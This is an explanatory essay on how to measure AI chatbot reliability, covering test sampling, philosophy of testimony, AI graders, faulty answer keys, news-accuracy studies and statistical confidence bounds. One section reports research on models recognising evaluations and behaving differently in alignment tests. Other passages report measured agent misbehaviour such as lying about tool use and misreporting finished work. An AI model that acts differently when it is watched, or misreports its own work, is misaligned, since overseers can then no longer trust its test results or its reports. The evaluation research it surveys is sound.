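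A large benchmark can also contain very few of the tasks that matter most. METR estimates time horizons using a set of 228 tasks, only five of which would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. One more success among those five would raise a model's success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points, but its overall rate by less than half a point. Five tasks also can't represent the variety of projects that take a skilled person two working days or more, however carefully METR chose them.

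### Tests that a system can recognise

Even a sample with exactly the same mix of subjects as real use could mislead if the system behaved differently when tested. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. A thermometer has no such ability, so someone calibrating it can assume that it works the same way in the laboratory as in a patient's mouth.

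By 2025, researchers had evidence that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, internal signs of this awareness grew steadily with size.

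Newer measurements show that many tests are easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each type of conventional test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

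Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested might reveal the problem. The UK AI Security Institute did this in simulated research tasks (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

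A lower figure is not necessarily reassuring, because a model may register that it is being tested without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the difference to build a *probe*, a simple formula that scores any new prompt as more like one or the other. They then tried the probe on real user messages and on questions from an honesty benchmark. Given one random example of each, the probe at each model's best layer gave the benchmark question the more test-like score over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

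The same models answered 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark three times each. Another language model judged the answers and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's score for a question also poorly predicted whether the answer would mention a test.

Real messages and benchmark questions differ in style and subject, so a probe could separate them partly on those grounds. But when Heidari and colleagues directly pushed models' internal activity towards the "test" side, remarks about being tested generally became more common in the models they tried. This suggests that the probe had found something connected with evaluation and not just a difference in style.

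Recognising a test matters only if it changes the results, which OpenAI states has already happened in alignment tests. The evidence is weaker for ordinary factual questions. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests. They detected no such reasoning in capability tests, although the model could identify those tests just as easily when asked. There is no obvious reason why a chatbot would give a different date for a battle because the question looks like an exam. The risk of changed results is greater in tests of whether the system cuts corners, deceives users or breaks rules.

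Where behaviour does change, a larger sample won't correct the result. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks that look like tests and in 5% of tasks from real users. Running 300 recognisable tests should produce about three violations, and running 300,000 should produce about 3,000. Both samples will put the rate at about 1%, but the larger one will have a much smaller margin of error around the wrong figure. As with Van Cleve's fridge, the error comes from the difference between the cases checked and the cases that matter, and only changing which cases are checked can reduce it.

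### Testing on real conversations

One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from ordinary use. Souly and colleagues took coding tasks that their own staff had given to an AI agent and reran them in a simulated environment that closely copied the original. The best model picked out the simulated transcript 62% of the time when shown it beside a real one, and most models did worse than chance. Scenarios that offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research remained easier to recognise as tests. Realistic tools and users can't fully disguise a test when people rarely give an AI system that kind of task.

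Williams and colleagues started from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the messages came from real use, the sample was close to a random draw from the operational profile. The method also removed most of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test. On all three of their measures, signs of evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

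They then compared their estimates with what happened after release. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused trouble for earlier models, the method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance.

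For GPT-5.4, however, the method's estimates of actual rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially. The method's worst error was predicting that the model would use the web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked.

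Even this sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. It also measures misbehaviour, so it doesn't give a general rate of factual error. OpenAI says that the technique could estimate any property of a model in use, but to measure factual accuracy, someone would still have to establish the right answer to each question. A very large sample can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where such failures are more likely and correcting for this afterwards, as in the fourth and fifth steps of the engineers' procedure.

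Outside testers can't use this method directly because they don't have the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants shared their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Using about 100,000 of these conversations, they predicted rates of misbehaviour in recent OpenAI models to within a factor of about three on average. The predictions were useful even though the sample came from volunteers and was two to three years out of date, which suggests that an imperfect profile can be much better than none.

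The predictions were much worse for agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or misreporting whether work was finished. Errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat contains few conversations of that sort, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages.

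## Checking outputs against facts

A sample of a chatbot's answers is evidence about its reliability only if someone knows the right answers. The testers in the example looked theirs up in reference books and a tax code. Other people wrote those sources, so the testers were comparing the chatbot's reports with more reports, rather than with the battles or chemicals themselves. Philosophers who think nobody can establish the general reliability of human testimony by checking it give this as one of their main reasons. It is a much weaker objection to testing an AI system, provided the right answers come from somewhere other than AI.

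### Coady's two objections

Coady, who gave reductionism its name, argued in 1992 that most supposed checks of testimony rest on other testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a hearer who relies on Bill to confirm what Alice told her. The hearer needs a reason to trust Bill, and if Carly provides it, the hearer needs a reason to trust Carly. Either the hearer eventually relies on Alice or Bill again, which is circular, or she needs an endless series of new people to vouch for the previous ones.

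She could avoid this problem by counting only what she has seen for herself, but Coady also objected that this would leave her with far too little evidence. Shogenji (2006) quotes his examples in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*: many people have never seen a birth, and most have never examined how blood circulates or read a fair sample of their country's laws. Nobody could personally confirm enough of history, medicine and physics to judge testimony about all three.

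Together, the objections create a dilemma, because the evidence that testimony is reliable is either circular or scarce. Some reductionists reply that people know enough about human nature to expect honesty, since anyone who makes false statements risks their reputation. Shogenji thinks the dilemma applies to this reply too, because much of what a person knows about human nature and society comes from other people.

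### Tacit confirmation

Shogenji's own reply is that a hearer can test a report without observing what it describes. If she hears that it is raining heavily, she can expect travellers to arrive late and nobody to be playing baseball, and she can check whether she is right. If the credibility of testimony makes an observation more likely, then making that observation raises the probability that testimony is credible. Formally, let *C* be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, *T* the fact that someone made a certain report, and *O* something the hearer can observe. If *P*(*O* | *C*, *T*) is greater than *P*(*O* | *T*), then *P*(*C* | *O*, *T*) is greater than *P*(*C* | *T*).

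But she usually needs other testimony to work out what to expect. In Shogenji's example, she hears a report of snow in Maine and tests it by looking at the roof of a southbound train. Her only reason to believe that such trains usually come from Maine is that people have told her so. Shogenji replies that she does not have to assume those people were right. She can assume only that they said it, which she heard herself, and make their credibility part of the hypothesis she is testing. She should expect snow on the roof if testimony is generally credible, but has no particular reason to expect it otherwise. Finding snow therefore supports the hypothesis, and she has not had to assume that the hypothesis is true.

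Shogenji calls the unplanned checks of everyday life *tacit confirmation*, and he argues that there are enough of them to justify trust in testimony. The arithmetic can support this. Suppose a hearer begins with a probability of 50% that testimony is credible, and her expectations come true 90% of the time if it is credible and 60% of the time if it isn't. Each success then multiplies the odds that it is credible by 1.5. Ten independent successes multiply them by about 58, which raises the probability to 98%.

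This answers the charge of circularity well but the charge of scarcity less well, because everyday checks catch only errors with visible effects. The calculation leaves out the possibility that testimony is credible where hearers can see its effects and poor everywhere else. In that case, hearers would still see the same snow and late travellers.

### Human experts as the standard

Testers of an AI system have an easier task than Coady's hearer. She has to justify trusting testimony as a whole, so she may not rely on any testimony. The testers are judging only one chatbot, so they can assume that vets and veterinary textbooks are reliable without assuming anything about the chatbot. A vet who marks the chatbot's answers about ferrets is a separate source, so the check avoids *epistemic circularity*, which means relying on a source to show that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia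 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* attributes the term in this sense to the philosopher William Alston.

Using experts also largely answers the objection about scarcity. Shogenji accepts, for the sake of argument, that a hearer may count only her own perceptions and memories as evidence. A laboratory doesn't have to follow this rule and can hire a vet, a tax lawyer and a historian, who can consult colleagues and archives. The remaining obstacles are practical. Experts are expensive, and on some questions no expert knows the answer.

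The conclusion depends on the experts' judgment. If vets share a mistaken belief about a drug and the chatbot repeats it, they will mark its answer right. So Reid's point that every checker already trusts something still applies. But most users would be content with a chatbot as reliable as a good vet.

### The fuel gauge

Checks are also circular when they rely on the source being tested. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates although she doesn't know whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. She does the same on many other occasions, finds that the gauge matches the tank every time, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this *bootstrapping* and considers it illegitimate.

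The match is no evidence that the gauge is accurate, because everything Roxanne believes about the tank came from the gauge. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and she was certain to find perfect agreement even if the gauge was stuck. A thousand more readings would add no evidence, but dipping a stick into the tank might show her on the first try that the gauge was wrong.

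In Vogel's story the gauge is in fact reliable, so reliabilism counts Roxanne's beliefs about the tank as knowledge, and nothing seems to stop her from using them to learn that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen showed that the same problem, known as the problem of *easy knowledge*, arises for any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. Any such theory makes it too easy to learn that the source is reliable.

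Philosophers could forbid such reasoning by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. But people would then need a second source to establish that the first is reliable, a third to establish that the second is, and so on. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, this requirement leads to scepticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the problem has no completely satisfactory solution.

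Like Reid, Alston argued that people can't show their senses to be reliable without relying on them. Testers of AI systems don't have to solve this problem, because they can check a chatbot by other means, as they can the fuel gauge. Alston also gave a reason to use independent checks. A crystal-ball gazer could use the ball to confirm its own past readings, so checking a source against itself can't separate sources that deserve trust from those that don't.

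Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of an answer is a weak check on that answer. Reid compared using reason to vindicate reason with asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users treat a chatbot's admission of a mistake as a correction and not merely as a different output. The second answer is sometimes better, but a user with no other source of information can't tell which one to believe.

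### AI graders and shared mistakes

Experts take a long time to grade answers, so researchers often use one language model to grade another's. Rabanser and colleagues did this to look for broken rules, and Williams and colleagues to look for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a large example from May 2026. Forum AI, a start-up, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. It graded the answers with its own AI model, which experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics had helped it build. The grader found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

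Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, complained that AI companies are "grading their own homework". An outside grader removes that conflict of interest, but if it is a language model, it may still make the same mistakes as the chatbots, because developers train many language models on similar text from the open web.

Let *f* be the chatbot's true failure rate, *c* the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and *r* the probability that it rejects a right one. The measured failure rate will be *f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*r*. The table shows this rate for a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time.

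| Grader | *c* | *r* | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Shares most of the chatbot's mistakes | 60% | 0% | 4% |
| Shares most of them and rejects some right answers | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Shares all of them | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last grader is in Roxanne's position. The third misses more than half of the chatbot's mistakes, and it comes close to the true figure only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

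A grader's own accuracy is a poor predictor of *c*. Suppose the grader would get 10% of the questions wrong. If the chatbot answers most of those questions correctly, the grader will catch nearly all of the chatbot's mistakes but will also reject some right answers. If the grader and the chatbot get the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answers, the grader will catch none of the mistakes.

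A trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, shows that models from different companies can make the same mistakes. From February 2026, its reporters put questions about claims they were checking to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models they asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT also accepted an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. If any of these four models had graded the other three on that image, it would probably have marked them right.

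Full Fact chose these cases because they were errors, so they don't provide a general value for *c*. Testers can estimate *c* for their own grader by having experts mark a random sample of the answers it accepted, along with some that it rejected. The AI grader can then mark most of the answers while the experts measure how reliable it is.

A check can also be circular because of its reference text. If a website publishes a chatbot's answer and a tester later uses that website as a reference, a match shows only that the chatbot's answers are consistent. The amount of AI-written text that testers could come across is growing. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin outlet has published more articles as propagandists use generative AI. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model supported false claims about King Charles with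 links to fake news articles. A tester who checked those claims with a quick web search might have found the same articles and marked the answer right.

Publishing a fact-check can also change chatbots' answers. Full Fact's reporters asked chatbots about a claim just before publishing an article on it, then asked again afterwards. Some models gave corrected answers within days, often citing the article. This was good for users, but the answers from before publication are better evidence of whether a chatbot can judge claims that nobody has checked yet, because afterwards it could find the right answer in the fact-check.

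### Faulty answer keys

When Shogenji's hearer finds no snow on the train, she knows that either the report of snow or the claim about where the train came from is false, but not which. A mismatch between a chatbot's answer and an answer key is ambiguous in the same way, since either could be wrong.

Suppose the key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions. Only answers to those questions can be marked wrongly, so the chatbot's true failure rate on the test is within *e* of the observed rate. If testers observe a failure rate of 5% and the key is wrong on 3% of questions, the true rate is between 2% and 8%.

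Both extremes are possible. In a test of 1,000 questions, these rates would mean that the testers marked 50 answers wrong and that 30 of the key's answers were wrong. If the chatbot answered all 30 of those questions correctly, the testers marked 30 correct answers as wrong, and it made only 20 mistakes. If it gave the same wrong answer as the key on all 30, the testers marked 30 mistakes as right, and the true total is 80. The total is more likely to be near 20 if the key's errors are careless slips, since a good chatbot is unlikely to repeat someone's typing error, and more likely to be near 80 if the chatbot and whoever wrote the key relied on the same mistaken source.

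Looking for faults in a key by rechecking only the answers that did not match it can introduce a bias, because the corrections can lower the failure rate but never raise it. Suppose that 25 of the 30 faults are among the 50 answers marked wrong, where the chatbot was right, and that it repeated the key's mistake on the other five. Testers who recheck only the 50 will reduce the count to 25, when the chatbot actually made 30 mistakes. They should also recheck a random sample of the answers that did match.

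Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If 1% of the key is wrong, even a perfect score is compatible with a 1% failure rate, so it can't establish the 99.9% accuracy that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind for high-stakes unsupervised work. Some benchmarks have far more errors. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. If all 24 faults had affected the marking, an observed failure rate of 20% would have been compatible with any true rate from zero to 68%.

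### Answers marked by journalists

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a study of AI assistants. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They put the same 30 core questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added questions about local affairs. Journalists marked more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion.

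*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives 45% as the share of answers with at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead a user. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and major accuracy errors in 20%. At least 6% must have had both, since those two figures add up to 51%. The 20% figure, rather than the headline's "nearly half", is the closest measure of how many answers were false. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

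Even checking accuracy sometimes took more than looking up a fact. The toolkit counts an answer as inaccurate if it is false or if it misrepresents a source it cites, and an answer can fail one test while passing the other. For example, Copilot said NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but by the time it answered, Sweden had joined and there were 32. ChatGPT, citing another source, wrote that a French politician lacked "experience". The Spanish journalist who marked the answer objected that the source suggested a lack of "preparation" and considered the difference very relevant, but another marker might have let it pass.

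The journalists also worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome. The EBU argues that AI assistants reduce traffic to trusted publishers, and it wants publishers to have more control over how assistants use their content. This is a reason for caution about borderline judgements, but it hardly affects the clear errors, such as giving the wrong number of NATO members, which anyone can verify.

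The study built on BBC research published in February 2025, and the EBU was looking for ways to continue the study on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July 2026 event, still gave the figures from October 2025, which describe chatbots that developers have since replaced or updated.

More recent studies by other organisations used different questions and standards, so their results don't form a trend. In NPR's experiment, researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR marked the answers using fact-checks from NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

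Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report on a benchmark that tests the same facts repeatedly. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. That would produce about 7,700 answers, while the checkers had only 22 facts to keep up to date. The chatbots were usually right, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

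One error shows how much work marking can involve. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. The checkers worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was correct, but the result wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. A marker who only wanted a rough figure might reasonably have accepted it.

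### Questions without an answer key

Many questions have no agreed answer to check a model's output against, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. For recommendations on such questions, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a *reliance certificate*, which records whether a model keeps to its recommendation when someone repeats or changes the question. They use the results to estimate how widely supported the recommendation is, which they call its epistemic warrant.

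| Tier | What the tester does | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Repeats the question | The same wording, ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | Puts the same decision differently | Reverses the two options, or asks which is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | Narrows the question | Asks about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | Widens it or moves to a related case | Asks about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

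The first tier that a recommendation fails determines its category, and one reversal is enough to fail a tier. A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 questions from public collections of chatbot conversations, covering 22 topics. Each question offered a choice between two options and had no easily verifiable answer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the altered versions, and seven models answered them. The number of recommendations with No Warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Sol also had the most recommendations with Strong Warrant, at 36.

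The questions had no answer key, so the researchers checked whether the categories meant anything by having people answer the same questions, with about 21 responses to each. People tended to agree more on the questions where a model's recommendation had earned a higher category. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.15, which was not statistically significant.

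Human agreement is an imperfect substitute for truth. One question was whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. Coal clearly does, but the reported level of agreement corresponds to a split of 14 people to 8.

A second dataset came closer to providing a ground truth. It had 40 questions in ten sets of four, with one question per category in each set. Subject experts wrote half of the sets and reviewed the other half, so each question had an expected category before any model answered. For all six models tested, the average category rose or stayed level in the expected order, and the trend was statistically significant for five. Exact matches ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 25% for random assignment.

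For 30 of these questions, experts had also identified the better option. Whenever a model's recommendation was rated above No Warrant, it matched the experts' choice. This is the strongest evidence that the certificate is related to correctness, but it comes from only 30 questions, all with answers clear enough for experts to choose.

The certificate can also expose weak recommendations that a model states with confidence. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence but changed their recommendation when the question was repeated.

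The test is strict about random errors. It uses about 30 repeated or altered questions for each recommendation, so a model whose answer changed by chance on only 2% of them would fail at least one tier about 45% of the time. But a model that makes the same mistake every time can pass every tier. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might earn Strong Warrant for every recommendation. They suggest first trying models on a wide variety of questions to identify any whose categories are uniformly high. This would reveal a model that was stubborn about everything, but probably not one that consistently repeated a mistake about a single drug.

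Suppose the chatbot has wrongly concluded that what is safe for dogs is safe for ferrets, and recommends the dogs' painkiller over a safer alternative. It would probably recommend the same drug if the owner repeated the question, reversed the order of the two drugs or added that her ferret was old. It is also likely to repeat the mistake in the third tier, where she might ask about small pets in general, because the mistake is itself an overgeneralisation. The chatbot would then earn Strong Warrant, even though the third tier seems to offer the best chance of exposing the mistake. To discover the error, the owner would need a source other than the chatbot, such as a vet who knows how the drug affects ferrets.

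## How much a clean sample proves

Assume now that the testers drew their 300 questions at random from the range they care about and that their answer key has no mistakes. Even a *clean* sample, one with no wrong answers, would not show that the chatbot never fails. A chatbot that gets one question in 200 wrong has a 22% chance of answering all 300 random questions correctly.

### The bound from clean tests

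If the failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chatbot gets each question right with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out every failure rate that would give a clean sample less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left is the one at which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so the bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

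This bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. For 300 clean answers, the bound is just under 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the chatbot gets at most 1% of the questions in the range wrong.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests required |
|---|---|
| More than 1% | 299 |
| More than 0.1% | 2,995 |
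| More than 0.01% | 29,956 |
| More than 0.001% | 299,572 |
| More than one in a million | about 3 million |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for high-stakes work, which would take roughly 3,000 to 300,000 tests without a failure.

A single error raises these numbers considerably. To support the 1% claim, testers need 473 questions if they allow for one wrong answer and 628 if they allow for two. They also have to choose the number of questions in advance, because adding more whenever an error turns up gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

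### Fifty domains

The bound applies only to the average over the whole range. If the 300 questions cover 50 domains equally, each domain gets six. Six right answers about animal medicines are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% in that domain, at 95% confidence.

To support the 1% claim for each domain separately, testers need 299 clean answers in each, or 14,950 in total. Even then, some of the 50 claims could easily be false. A domain with a failure rate just above 1% has nearly a 5% chance of passing, and if all 50 domains had that failure rate, the chance of at least one passing would be about 92%.

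Testers who want 95% confidence that all 50 claims are true can divide the 5% risk equally, allowing 0.1% per domain. Each domain then needs 688 clean answers, or 34,400 in total. This method, the Bonferroni correction, works even if results in different domains are related. With a thousand domains, the total would be 986,000.

### Similar prompts

So far the tests have been independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one question. A chatbot that answers one variant correctly will probably answer the others correctly, so each extra variant adds less evidence than a new question would.

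Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For 3,000 prompts in 100 groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the prompts count as about 441 independent ones. A clean result then supports a bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent.

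The formula was designed for surveys, but a direct calculation for a clean sample gives a similar answer. Suppose the chatbot makes all its mistakes on a few bad topics, where it gets 20% of prompts wrong. Thirty prompts on a bad topic would almost certainly expose at least one mistake, so if the sample is clean, all 100 sampled topics are probably good. By the rule of three, at most 3% of all topics are bad, which makes the overall error rate at most 20% of 3%, or 0.6%. More prompts on the same 100 topics would hardly lower this figure. Spreading the same 3,000 prompts over 600 topics, with five on each, would make them equivalent to about 1,667 independent prompts.

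Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean sample, because it contains no failures that could cluster. They have to estimate it from earlier tests in which the system, or one like it, failed.

### What the 95% refers to

In classical statistics, "95% confidence" that this chatbot's failure rate is at most 1% means that a system with a higher failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the chatbot's failure rate is at most 1%. That probability also depends on how common good systems were to begin with.

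For example, a laboratory gives 299 questions to each of 1,000 chatbots. Ten have a failure rate of 0.1%, and the other 990 have a rate just above 1%. On average, about 7 of the ten good chatbots and 49 of the 990 poor ones will get every question right. The procedure worked as intended, since fewer than 5% of the poor chatbots passed. But only about 13% of the chatbots that passed are good.

Selective publication makes a clean sample weaker evidence. If a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot on 300 questions each, and every version has a failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will answer all of them correctly. A reader who sees only that result might think a version with a 1% failure rate had less than a 5% chance of producing it.

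Bayesian statistics gives the probability that a particular system's failure rate is at most some limit *b*, but the tester must first assign a probability to each possible failure rate (the *prior*). The test results then update these probabilities (the *posterior*). A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the rate is at most *b* is then 1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>. With 298 clean tests, one fewer than the classical method requires, the probability that the rate is at most 1% is 95%.

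The same calculation is much less reassuring about future use. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the next *m* answers will all be right is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 298 clean tests, that probability is 99.7% for the next answer, 50% for the next 299 and 23% for the next 1,000. These figures are consistent with the 95%, because even a failure rate well below 1% produces errors over hundreds of uses.

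Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached almost the same result for programs that run continuously. Using a slightly different prior to represent ignorance, they found that a program that has run for some period without failure has even odds of running for as long again. They prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives the probability of the event people care about. In their view, the classical reading is "rather contrived" because it refers to experiments that nobody performed.

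But the uniform prior doesn't represent ignorance, because it implies a 50% chance that the chatbot gets more than half of all questions wrong and only a 1% chance that its failure rate is 1% or less. Most of the confidence gained from the 298 clean tests comes from ruling out very high failure rates that nobody seriously suspected. A tester who mainly worries that the chatbot might be wrong 1.5% of the time should find the tests less reassuring.

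### Counting prior confidence

*Conservative Bayesian inference* spares the tester from inventing a complete prior. The tester states only what the evidence supports, such as 50% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leaves the least confidence in the system after the tests.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let *b* be the higher rate that the tester wants to rule out. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that the worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. For a clean sample these are easy to find:

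1. Among failure rates up to ε, the one that makes a clean sample least likely is ε itself, so the worst prior puts the whole of θ there.
2. Rates above *b* make the claim false, and the one that makes a clean sample most likely is just above *b*. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − θ there.
3. It puts nothing between ε and *b*, since any weight there would count in favour of the claim.

By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after *n* clean tests that the failure rate is at most *b* is then at least

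θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

With ε = 0.1%, *b* = 1% and 299 clean tests, the sample multiplies the odds in the system's favour by about 15. The resulting confidence depends on the odds before testing.

| Prior confidence θ | Worst-case confidence after 299 clean tests | Clean tests required for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 83 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 326 |
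| 0.1 | 62% | 569 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 834 |
| 0.001 | 1.5% | 1,089 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The 13% matches the laboratory with 1,000 chatbots, where 1% were good and the rest were just bad enough to make the claim false.

Zhao and colleagues used the method to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study gives the classical answer of 275 million miles. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than humans, the figure falls to 69 million, and with 10% it rises to 476 million. The formula above also gives these last two figures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce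 the testing to a feasible level.

These calculations show how much the lack of a prior general check matters, since θ has to come from evidence other than the sample. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the vehicle. They admit that nobody has worked out how to justify prior confidence high enough for the safety levels people now want. Dong and colleagues, who tested image classifiers, suggest that evidence about individual components could be a source of prior confidence.

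A developer's track record might give some prior confidence in a chatbot. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. Starting from ignorance about how often the method works, they put the probability that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If ten earlier models had all met the 0.1% target, θ for the eleventh would be 11/12, or about 92%. But confirming that all ten met the target would take about 3,000 clean tests for each. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar a new product is to the old ones.

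### When clean tests lower confidence

In every row of the table above, more clean tests either raise confidence or leave it at zero. This depends on the tests being independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption and find that a long run of successes can eventually lower confidence in a system.

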